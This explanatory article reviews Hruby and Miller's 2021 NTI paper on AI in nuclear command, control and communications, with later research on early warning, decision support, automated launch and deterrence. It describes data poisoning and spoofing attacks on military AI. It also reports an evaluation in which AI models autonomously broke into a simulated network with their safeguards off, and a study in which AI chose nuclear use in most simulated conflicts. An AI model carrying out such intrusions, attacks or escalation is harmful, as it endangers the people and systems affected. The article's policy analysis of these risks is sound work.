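# Hruby and Miller's 2021 NTI Paper on Managing AI Risks in Nuclear-Weapon Systems

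## What is the Hruby and Miller paper, and how does it judge a use of AI?

*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* is a policy paper by Jill Hruby and M. Nina Miller on possible uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that control, launch and deliver nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organisation in Washington that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, published it in August 2021. Hruby and Miller judge each use separately. They cautiously support using AI to keep communication links working, but oppose letting it launch a retaliatory strike.

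Hruby is a mechanical engineer who spent 34 years at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and directed it from July 2015 to May 2017. She began the paper during a year as a fellow at NTI and finished it while working there part time. According to NTI's biography of her, the Senate confirmed her in July 2021 as head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US stockpile of nuclear warheads. The paper came out about a month after she took charge of the agency, but she wrote it as an outside expert and it states no government policy. Miller was an NTI intern in the summer and autumn of 2019 and, by the time of NTI's announcement, a doctoral student in security studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

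The subject already had a small literature. Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) reported on workshops that RAND, a US research institute, held with nuclear and AI specialists. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green asked which states would be most tempted to automate. Hruby and Miller also drew on *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, and on Dumbacher and Stoutland's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (2020), NTI's own report about digital technology in the US arsenal.

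### Nuclear command and the idea of stability

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat that whoever attacks will suffer a nuclear attack in return. The threat is credible only if a state has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons and the systems for ordering their use would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Accurate weapons can now destroy missiles in fixed silos, which is largely why the United States, Russia and China put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers.

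Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American version collects information on threats, passes it to the president, advises on possible responses, carries the president's choice to the forces and controls their targeting. In 2021, Hruby and Miller counted more than 200 separate systems within NC3, which as a whole was over 30 years old and built with a massive Russian attack in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 and notes that the Defense Department is replacing many of them. This replacement is the main opportunity to introduce AI.

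Hruby and Miller judge each use of AI partly by its effect on strategic stability, a term they do not define. It usually means that nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up their arsenals (arms-race stability). Geist and Lohn add first-strike stability, which exists when no state can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation, and they point out that these aims conflict. Overwhelming, automatic retaliation is the best deterrent to a surprise attack, but it is very dangerous in a crisis, when leaders move nuclear forces to send signals and may misread one another. One use of AI can therefore strengthen one kind of stability and weaken another, so calling it "stabilising" is unclear unless the writer specifies which kind.

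A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may plan to launch under attack, which means firing after it detects incoming missiles and before they land. Hruby and Miller estimate that this leaves about 15 minutes in an attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer: Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2024) cites a lower estimate of under 10 minutes for the president to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Much of the appeal of AI is in using it during these few minutes, but that is also where much of the danger is, because nobody can call back a ballistic missile launched on a false alarm.

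The other recurring issue is how far people should stay involved. A human in the loop makes the final decision, a human on the loop supervises a system that acts, and a human out of the loop has no part in the decision. A military may choose differently for different tasks. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued before Congress that humans should be on the loop instead of in it for missile detection, for the sake of speed. But Hruby and Miller read all US statements up to 2021 as keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

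### What the authors mean by AI

The paper uses "AI" to cover two rather different technologies. The first, rules-based AI, consists of if-then instructions that people write by hand, as in aircraft autopilots and the feedback controls of nuclear power plants. Such a system is dependable in conditions its designers foresaw, but writing the rules takes a lot of labour. Nuclear forces have used this sort of automation for decades. Horowitz and colleagues give the examples of early warning, the rapid retargeting of missiles, and rockets that beam launch codes down to silos.

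Machine learning works from examples rather than written rules. An algorithm finds patterns in a large body of data and uses them to classify or predict, so its results are probabilistic. This makes it useful where nobody can write down the rules, such as spotting something abnormal in hours of reconnaissance video. It can also find solutions that people miss. Hruby and Miller cite AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions at the board game Go with moves no human player had tried. But the patterns it finds can mislead, since two things can occur together in the data without either causing the other.

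Hruby and Miller cite Horowitz and colleagues, who expected nuclear systems to stay mostly with rules-based AI because the consequences of failure are so severe, but they consider both kinds. They set aside more general AI because they thought it was a decade or two from maturity. That part is now dated, since the paper appeared 15 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and doesn't discuss today's general-purpose language models. The decision aids they have in mind merge sensor data, flag images or simulate an opponent's likely next moves, and an officer couldn't question any of them in plain English.

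### Why AI might fail in a nuclear setting

The first weakness Hruby and Miller list is a shortage of data. An AI system can fail suddenly and completely when it meets a situation outside its rules or training, which engineers call brittle failure. Sensors have recorded many ballistic missile launches, so an algorithm can learn what a launch looks like. For a new or little-tested missile, designers may have to add simulated data from physical models of how the rocket burns. Data on breakdowns of early-warning systems are even scarcer, so designers would have to construct many of the cases themselves. Any mistake in the simulation would then carry over into the warning. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, raises the same objection.

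An enemy can also tamper with the data. In data poisoning, the attacker slips misleading examples into the training set, and the fault may stay hidden until the system makes an error. In spoofing, the attacker alters the input to a trained system, for example by changing an image in a way that no person would notice but that causes the algorithm to misclassify it. An adversary might hide a missile launch this way, and a third party might fake signs of an attack. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues knew of only partial remedies for spoofing. But the weakness can also favour stability. Geist and Lohn report that a group at one of the RAND workshops, which included a prominent AI specialist, argued that states could protect their second strike by using these tricks to stop an enemy's AI from tracking their missile launchers.

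Machine learning can also produce results that nobody can explain. The designers of a neural network, the most common kind of machine-learning system, can inspect every number inside it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. If such a network reported that a missile was heading for a command centre, the officer on duty might have no way of finding out in time what in the satellite and radar data led to that result. Hruby and Miller warn that a human in the loop may struggle to notice an error, or to work out an independent answer in the minutes available.

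Some people trust machines too little, which Hruby and Miller call the trust gap. In experiments that Horowitz and colleagues describe, people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person when both made mistakes. The opposite error, automation bias, is trusting a machine's output even when it conflicts with one's own expert judgement. It tends to develop once people come to believe in a system.

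Horowitz and colleagues illustrate automation bias with a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which US Army Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing but accepted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

A nuclear case ended better in 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system registered five American ICBM launches and gave the alert its highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even, had what he later called a funny feeling in his gut, and correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. Dismissing a genuine warning on a similar hunch would be an example of the trust gap, and an officer might not be able to tell the two situations apart at the time.

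Hruby and Miller propose better testing and keeping a human involved, and these cases bear on the second proposal. Hruby and Miller concede that people will not necessarily catch a machine's mistakes. They claim only that people and machines together are more reliable than machines alone.

Bias can also enter through the data or the rules. Amazon's experimental hiring tool rejected female applicants because most of the people the company had hired before were men. In a nuclear system, the equivalent would be a mistaken belief about an adversary. Geist and Lohn write that Russian military analysts tend to assume that present and future American capabilities pose a dire threat. A tool built on those analysts' judgements would probably reproduce the assumption and present it to a leader as a finding.

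Secrecy makes all these faults harder to correct. Commercial machine learning has advanced in large part because researchers share data and models openly and learn quickly from one another's results. Much of the data for a nuclear application would be classified, and Hruby and Miller doubt that commercial success will carry over where feedback is secret or slow. The US Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy offered a partial answer by proposing work with outside researchers on open problems such as disaster relief. That may build skill, but it doesn't give outsiders access to missile-warning data. Formal test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) might make up for this, but in 2021 it was at a very early stage for AI.

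### The method and the ranking

Hruby and Miller divide nuclear forces into functions, imagine what AI could do in each, and assess each use's benefit, risk and effect on strategic stability. Benefit mostly means doing the existing job faster, more completely or more dependably. Risk covers the chance that the AI fails or that an enemy subverts it, and the consequences if either happens. Stability depends on how other states react, so a use of AI can reduce it even when the technology works. For example, the better AI is at finding mobile missiles before launch, the more the owner of the missiles has to fear. Geist and Lohn go further and argue that a rival only has to believe such a system works for it to undermine stability.

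The paper looks at a near term of 0–5 years from publication, which ended in August 2026, and a mid term of 5–10 years, which runs to 2031. Hruby and Miller separate four functions within NC3: reliable communication, early warning, decision support (tools that describe the situation or set out options for a human who decides) and automated retaliatory launch. The fifth use is in the weapons themselves, as fully autonomous systems that could change course, identify a target or loiter without human involvement. Hruby and Miller cover war-gaming, physical security, missile defence and arms-control monitoring only briefly because they consider these less important to nuclear stability.

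Their comparison of the five uses comes out as follows.

| Use of AI | Benefit | Risk | Effect on strategic stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable communication | Greatest within NC3 | Lowest within NC3 | Most stabilising within NC3 |
| Decision support | Real | Needs close consideration | Needs close consideration |
| Early warning | Real | Needs close consideration | Likely stabilising with today's sensors; could destabilise with more advanced ones |
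| Automated retaliatory launch | Some states might see one | Highest within NC3 | Most destabilising within NC3 |
| Fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems | Some operational gains | High | Destabilising |

Hruby and Miller give differing assessments of decision support. In the executive summary, they group it with reliable communication as relatively low in risk and likely stabilising, and in their summary of the NC3 uses they also call its risks manageable. In the final comparison they are more cautious and group it with early warning, among the uses whose risks and effects on stability need close study. NTI's web page for the paper carries only the executive summary, so people who read only that page see the more favourable assessment of the tools that would be closest to a leader's decision.

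These judgements are all qualitative. Hruby and Miller assign no probabilities or scores and give no rule for how much benefit would justify a given risk, so another analyst could ask the same questions about the same uses and rank them differently. The evidence is also thin, since Hruby and Miller say they hypothesised most of the uses from general knowledge of AI and nuclear systems. They had little else to rely on. Vincent Boulanin, the lead author of the SIPRI study, said in SIPRI's announcement of it that nuclear-armed states had not been open about AI in their nuclear forces and that answers about its adoption could "only be speculative". Hruby and Miller hope others will build a scoring procedure, and the research they want the United States to prioritise includes developing "a framework for evaluating risk".

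## Where does the paper see benefits from AI in nuclear command and control?

Hruby and Miller see benefits from AI in three parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): keeping messages moving, warning of an attack and helping leaders decide what to do. AI would maintain the communication links without changing the content of the messages. In warning and decision support, it would shape what leaders believe is happening, and most of the disagreement is about these two uses.

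### Reliable communication

Officers use nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) links to pass on warnings, connect the president with advisers and send orders to the forces. Hruby and Miller propose using AI to defend this network against hackers and to reroute messages when part of it fails.

Organisations outside the nuclear field have used automated, AI-based cyber defences, such as spam filters, antivirus engines and intrusion detectors, since at least 2005. In NC3, similar software could run several detection algorithms at once and help identify an attacker from patterns of behaviour. The need for such defences grows as digital equipment replaces the old systems, and Hruby and Miller think even a network with no known outside connection could have a way in. A zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the defenders don't yet know about, could still get past the software.

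The United States now relies on spare communication routes through space, through the air and over land for resilience. An AI system that monitored the whole network could choose the best route at any moment and set up new ones after an attack. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, puts this among the lower-risk uses in an essay for *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Long cites the precedent of early packet switching, the technique underneath the internet, which engineers developed for networks that an attack had disrupted.

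Both jobs also give attackers new targets. An intruder could tamper with the defensive algorithm, or feed it data that make an attack look like normal traffic. By the same logic, someone who falsified a routing program's readings could steer messages onto a link that was blocked or that they controlled. Because machine learning is opaque, the defenders might not notice. Hruby and Miller therefore want militaries to try these tools in less dangerous systems first.

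Hruby and Miller reported in 2021 that, according to experts, attackers were not yet successfully using AI to learn and improve their methods. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The models' cyber safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access. Constantin (2026) wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The result doesn't show that an AI could break into NC3, but the 2021 remark is out of date. The result strengthens the argument for automated defence and makes any weakness in that defence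 matter more.

Hruby and Miller judge both uses likely to be stabilising. A state that trusts its communication links can expect its forces to work as planned, and an adversary that doubts hacking will succeed has less reason to rely on it. Rerouting could also slow escalation. Nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share communication systems, and US and Russian doctrine in 2021 allowed a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure. If the network recovered quickly from such an attack, leaders would have less reason to respond with nuclear weapons. The exception to this stabilising effect is a lopsided race, in which one state acquires strong AI defences, or the means to defeat other states' defences, and its rivals do not.

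### Early warning with today's sensors

An American alert starts when an infrared satellite detects a possible missile launch. The alert goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, where analysts try to determine whether it is real. They look for the same missile on ground-based radar and check the calculations of its path and likely target. They stop the notification if they conclude that it is an error. If they believe the threat is real, they send the information to military and political leaders. According to Hruby and Miller, the president then has about 15 minutes to decide in an ICBM attack.

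Specialists call this use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology." It works because a fault that causes a false reading on an infrared satellite is unlikely to affect a radar in the same way. Russia places its human check differently. An automated warning goes to the leadership, while a duty officer reports on a separate channel and can argue against passing the warning further.

In the American warning process, AI could make the first analysis at satellite and radar sites faster and more complete. At NORAD, it could combine the satellite and radar data with other intelligence, or compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches from the same place. It could also look for patterns of error that point to a faulty sensor.

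Hruby and Miller describe a further step, in which the system sends an alert before radar confirms an attack, because satellites have already detected preparations at the launch site. This would give leaders the most time possible, and their advisers would update the options if radar then failed to confirm the attack. The drawback is that leaders would begin to deliberate about nuclear war based on data from only one kind of sensor.

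The shortage of real data is most serious here. Nobody has carried out a large nuclear attack, so the system would have to learn partly from simulations. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a later NTI study based on interviews with 32 experts, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest having several distinct models vote on each warning, so that one model's error doesn't become a false alarm. That would help if the models made different mistakes, but models trained on the same simulated attacks could well make the same ones.

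Long is less worried. The United States already automates much of its infrared and radar data processing, and Long considers the added risk of an AI false alarm modest compared with the risk of one from the existing system. But this comparison covers only whether a missile is really there. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that deciding whether a launch is a threat also takes political and military context, which an AI system may lack.

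Hruby and Miller conclude that AI used with today's sensors is likely stabilising "if the risks are managed". They reason that a state prepared to launch under attack is less dangerous when its leaders have more time and fuller information, though they add that faster warning is not necessarily the best way to gain that time. Managing the risks includes making the AI transparent and testing it continuously, but they write that neither such systems nor the test protocols existed in 2021.

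### Early warning with new sensors

Hruby and Miller reach a different verdict when AI is combined with new sensor networks, and they give two cases. The first is tracking hypersonic missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Ground radar detects them late, and their manoeuvres make their targets hard to predict. Some specialists think 24 satellites could keep at least two sensors on such a missile throughout the middle of its flight, and the Pentagon was considering a layer of dozens to hundreds of satellites. People could not process that much data in time, so AI would have to match the observed flight to possible paths and valuable targets. Its predictions would improve as it tracked the missile for longer, but leaders would then have less time to act on them.

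Washington would see a network that can track hypersonic missiles as stabilising, because it would recover warning time those missiles had taken away. Moscow says it wants nuclear-armed hypersonic missiles mainly to get past US missile defences, so to Russian planners the network would look like the first half of a system for shooting them down. The same tracking data could serve both purposes, so an American promise to use the data only for warning would be hard to believe.

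Hruby and Miller describe how the competition might continue. Russia could look for other ways past the defences, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo it was already developing. The United States might respond with underwater sensors, which could eventually find the submarines that carry Russia's second-strike weapons. Even the ability to tell a nuclear attack from a conventional one, which they call perhaps the most stabilising feature of the new sensors, could add to this competition by helping missile defences tell real warheads from decoys.

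The second case is spotting mobile missiles before launch. China and North Korea depend heavily on these missiles for their second strike. AI that searched satellite images quickly enough could locate them or detect crews preparing to fire, giving the side with the satellites advance notice. The other side might fear losing its whole force in a first strike, and could respond by planning to launch on warning, planning to strike first or building more missiles. Hruby and Miller judge this capability destabilising, and seriously destabilising if a state combines it with better missile tracking.

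In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, also thinks that AI able to track mobile launchers and submerged submarines reliably would increase the incentive to strike first, and more so if a state also automated its decisions. The kind of deception that the RAND workshop group proposed is one check on this. Hruby and Miller call it AI camouflage and think it might fool an algorithm more easily than a human analyst.

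### Decision support

Tools for situational awareness collect and combine information, pick out anomalies and suggest what may happen next. Project Maven, a Pentagon experiment that began in 2017, is an early example of using AI to sort surveillance images and video so that analysts can concentrate on the important frames. Other tools would list a leader's options and their likely results. Conventional software can already estimate the blast and radiation from a strike, given the weather and the population nearby. Hruby and Miller see more of a role for AI in predicting how the opponent would respond, perhaps by having a system play against itself to simulate the next few steps of a conflict.

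Hruby and Miller describe the benefit as relief from pressure. A good tool might show a president that no massive attack was under way, even while panic spread on social media. It might also clarify which actions would escalate a conflict and which could keep it from reaching nuclear use.

The main danger comes from outside the nuclear command, control, and communications system (NC3). The US military is building Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a network that links its conventional forces and will probably use AI to interpret what they report. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that "JADC2 has to inform NC3". An error in a conventional tool could therefore reach NC3 even if NC3 contained no AI. For example, a system might treat two unrelated enemy actions as parts of one plan, and the president's advisers would receive that interpretation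 as part of the general picture. Russia's National Defense Control Center, which opened in 2014, handles nuclear and conventional threats in one place, and Russia has announced that an upgrade will add AI for decision making.

The executive summary's description of decision support as "relatively low risk" is therefore harder to accept than the final comparison's call for close consideration, partly because the term covers very different tools, as Long's essay shows. American presidents have long had the Nuclear Decision Handbook, a binder of reference material for decisions made under time pressure. Long imagines putting its contents on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then having the software offer information that the president seems to want but hasn't asked for, and finally having it recommend a course of action with pros and cons. Each step is small and might be reasonable,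 but each probably adds risk. "Relatively low risk" is a fair description of the tablet, but it greatly understates the risk of software that recommends a course of action. Participants in the FAS discussion thought that AI in decision support could present extreme risks.

Peters (2026) argues for going further in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, wants US planners to use AI models of Chinese leaders, their aims and their forces. In one invented example, planners ask what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, 20% of no response, 10% of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and 2% of one on Hawaii. Commanders would consider these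 figures along with other information, and people would still make the decisions.

Planners already have to guess how an enemy will react, and they may guess poorly. Peters makes a strong argument that if AI predicts better, it is irresponsible not to use it. Shaw and colleagues likewise suggest that AI could find ways out of a crisis that no adviser had thought of.

But that condition is very hard to verify for nuclear use. China and the United States have never had a nuclear exchange against which to check a forecast, and the small percentages matter most. A planner might accept a 2% risk of losing Hawaii but refuse a 10% risk, and the historical record couldn't show which number was right. Peters also cites a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. That result supports Peters's position that people should keep the decision, but it also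 casts some doubt on how well such models represent human restraint.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Like most defenders of these tools, Peters relies on a person to weigh the machine's answer. Later work mostly supports Hruby and Miller's warning that this person may not catch the machine's errors, and it identifies problems they did not discuss.

Shaw and colleagues began from a concern among NTI's scientific advisers that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". Several of the experts they interviewed feared "good decisions based on bad information", where a president could reason well but choose wrongly because an adversary had corrupted sensor data or planted a fake video of a trusted official. One interviewee worried that a language model could instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, and a president might assume that the staff had thought hard about it.

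Hruby and Miller mostly picture an officer looking at the output of a known AI system. Shanahan expects AI to spread through intelligence, surveillance and conventional command, with errors passing from one system to the next, so leaders may not realise that AI has shaped what they are reading or know to check it. Shanahan would at least require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

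Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the 2024 agreement between China and the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons "a valuable first step", with much work still to do. Such an agreement requires a human to give the order but doesn't address how that person will know whether their information is true.

The evidence in this debate is expert judgement. Shaw and colleagues present a range of views rather than a consensus, and neither they nor Shanahan report an experiment with nuclear staff. Still, the argument fits the case of the Patriot crews in Iraq.

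A human check is most useful when the person has something independent to check against. NORAD's analysts have this today because they can compare a satellite detection with a radar track. If software merged the two before anyone saw them, the analysts would get a clearer picture but lose the comparison. AI's speed can also weaken the check, and faster warning helps only if leaders use the extra minutes to think. At the FAS discussion, one panellist argued that delaying a response to a possible nuclear escalation can calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy.

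### What militaries have adopted

The period Hruby and Miller called the near term has passed, and there is still little public evidence of adoption. The broadest claim comes from the FAS report, which summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists in February 2026. It describes AI as "already integrated into components of NC3" but names no system. Five months earlier, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3.

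The two statements may be closer than they look, because FAS counts a wide range of supporting functions, including maintenance and surveillance, while Shanahan means direct use in NC3 systems and formal decision procedures. Shanahan's statement is still hard to reconcile with testimony quoted in the same article. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making".

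For the United States, the published evidence on each use is as follows.

| Use | Public evidence | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Scharre and Depp report progress on AI in NC3 cybersecurity | Which systems have it and how well it works |
| Message rerouting | Proposals only | Any use in NC3 |
| Early warning | Hruby and Miller cite reports of Pathfinder, a NORAD project to combine sensor data; Agahi describes Northrop Grumman's work in 2024 on machine learning to reduce false missile tracks | That NORAD relies on machine learning to confirm an attack |
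| Prelaunch detection | Long, writing for FAS, says that machine learning does much of the first sorting of satellite images used in targeting | That AI can reliably find mobile missiles |
| Decision support | Strategic Command's stated plan; AI in conventional planning | That any AI tool advises on nuclear options |

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) invited companies to propose AI that would combine satellite images, radar and classified intelligence on missile threats and deliver results within five seconds. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the project as a tool for missile defence. The invitation does not show that a working system exists. In it, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which are close to the conditions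 that Hruby and Miller set. DIU also asks for alerts that can feed "automated workflows" as well as human analysts.

Conventional forces have adopted AI faster than nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp write that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations against Iran. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on another tool for commanders. Hruby and Miller expected cyber defence and decision support to be the first uses of AI in NC3. The evidence fits their forecast for cyber defence, but the documented decision-support tools are in conventional forces, and Hruby and Miller feared that errors would spread from there.

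## Why does the paper reject automated launch and fully autonomous nuclear weapons?

Hruby and Miller consider automated retaliatory launch the most dangerous use of AI in nuclear command because a failure could result in a nuclear attack. In such a system, a machine carries out some or all of the steps in a nuclear counterstrike, whether or not a person must approve it. AI that helps with warning or decisions can mislead a leader, but the leader still has to order the attack. Hruby and Miller also favour a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons, which they regard as technically immature and too unpredictable for an adversary to interpret.

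### The Soviet Perimeter system

The only known system for automated retaliation is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1986. Soviet planners feared that an American attack would kill or cut off the leaders before they could order a response. As Hruby and Miller describe it, sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear detonations. If the system detected detonations and had also lost contact with the leadership, there was a set period in which someone could still deactivate it. If no one did, Perimeter transferred launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker, who could then fire communication rockets that would transmit launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

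Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, add that the sensors measured radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure, and began monitoring only once the system was on. By this account, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority, while people decided whether to activate the system and whether to launch.

Hruby and Miller write only that it is "widely believed" that a human must authorise a Perimeter launch. Recent descriptions present the system as the backup to Kazbek, Russia's main nuclear command system, but Perimeter's current capabilities are unknown, and media reports that it uses some AI are unconfirmed. Its known sequence doesn't need machine learning, and Schwartz and Horowitz use it in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) as an example of a hard-coded, rules-based system. It is therefore a precedent for delegating launch authority under preset conditions, but not for letting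 a learned model judge whether a war has begun.

### Why a state might want automation

Hruby and Miller expect some states to keep the option of automated launch open, and one reason is the fear, which the Soviets had, of losing the leader. James Winnefeld, a retired US admiral, proposed another way to address that fear in 2019, called "decide under attack". While missiles appeared to be in flight, the president would decide what the military should do if nuclear explosions began and the president died. The military would act on that decision only after confirming multiple nuclear explosions and waiting a number of hours. Requiring confirmed explosions protects against false alarms, since a faulty sensor can't cause an explosion. But the plan works only if enough weapons and communication links survive the wait.

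A state with a small or poorly protected arsenal may not have time to wait. If its leader expects to lose the missiles in a first strike, having a machine launch them immediately may look safer than sending orders over vulnerable links. Better detection of mobile missiles before launch would increase this fear, so one state's new sensors could give another state a reason to automate. Winnefeld's plan wouldn't help such a state, because its missiles could be destroyed before the waiting period ended.

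Others argue that war is becoming too fast for people. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American military educators, proposed in 2019 that the United States build an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces. They repeated the proposal in a later article, cited in Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). Hruby and Miller reply that it is hard to justify fighting a nuclear war at machine speed when the weapons exist mainly to deter. The speed argument also seems weak for the United States because its submarines at sea should survive an attack on its silos and could retaliate later.

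A modern system could also do more than Perimeter. AI could control the order and timing of launches against preplanned targets and, in the longer term, choose the attack plan just before launch, for example to avoid missile defences. Hruby and Miller note that such a system would optimise the attack without anyone having to face the reality of it.

### How an automated launch could go wrong

Hruby and Miller cite two scenarios from the risk researcher Anthony Barrett. Perimeter might mistake a meteorite strike for American nuclear detonations, or it might launch after a terrorist attack cut its communication lines. If the published description is right, neither error alone would trigger a launch, because the system needs both apparent detonations and silence from the leadership, but a meteorite that hit near Moscow could cause both.

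The duty officers in the bunker would then be the last safeguard, and automation bias could lead them to accept the machine's conclusion. They would be in a worse position than Petrov was in 1983, because he could report a suspected malfunction to his superiors, while they would take over only when nobody above them was answering. They would have authority to launch and very little independent information to check the alarm against.

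A machine-learning system would add the problems of scarce data and manipulated inputs, which AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also cites as reasons not to trust AI with nuclear decisions. Poorly chosen data can also be dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for assessing the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets gave it mainly data that confirmed their existing beliefs about American aggression, and its biased output contributed to the war scare of 1983, when they raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

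Speed makes any of these errors harder to correct. In the 2010 "flash crash," automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear strike. According to Hruby and Miller, US decision makers have concluded that the danger of accidental nuclear war outweighs any benefit of retaliating without human involvement.

### Would automation strengthen deterrence?

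Hruby and Miller acknowledge, as Geist and Lohn do, that automatic retaliation might deter an attack. No state has openly used an automated launch system to threaten another, so this can't be tested against the historical record. The closest evidence comes from survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, political scientists at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pennsylvania.

Using nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate in kind is close to suicidal, so the target may not believe the threat. Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two cars race towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, and the other driver can see that. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system could make a nuclear threat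 more believable in the same way, because the destruction a nuclear war would cause doesn't affect a computer's decision to launch unless someone programs the computer to take it into account.

They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a second version, in which he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Some read that Putin kept control of the launch, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In the AI version, British and American intelligence confirmed that the system was on.

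The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. The second survey was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who each read both nuclear threats in random order. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the threat Putin controlled.

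| Measure | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

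The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the most puzzling. The MPs thought the automated threat was no more likely to be carried out, yet they were less willing to defy it, though by only 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down.

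Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first public survey, 35% of respondents thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not. Explicit threats also worked against Russia's interests by increasing public support for British military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament.

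In *Delegating Destruction*, the journal version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence on automation "somewhat inconsistent". Their August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, says more simply that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". The first public survey supports both claims, but each of the other two samples supports only one. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that such a system would be extremely dangerous. They do not recommend that any state build one, but they think governments should prepare for an adversary who is tempted to try.

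The experiments also test a different claim from the one Hruby and Miller consider. Perimeter was meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas the imaginary Putin uses automation to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is already fairly believable, so automation probably adds less to it. The results are better evidence that automation could help an aggressor than that it would prevent a first strike.

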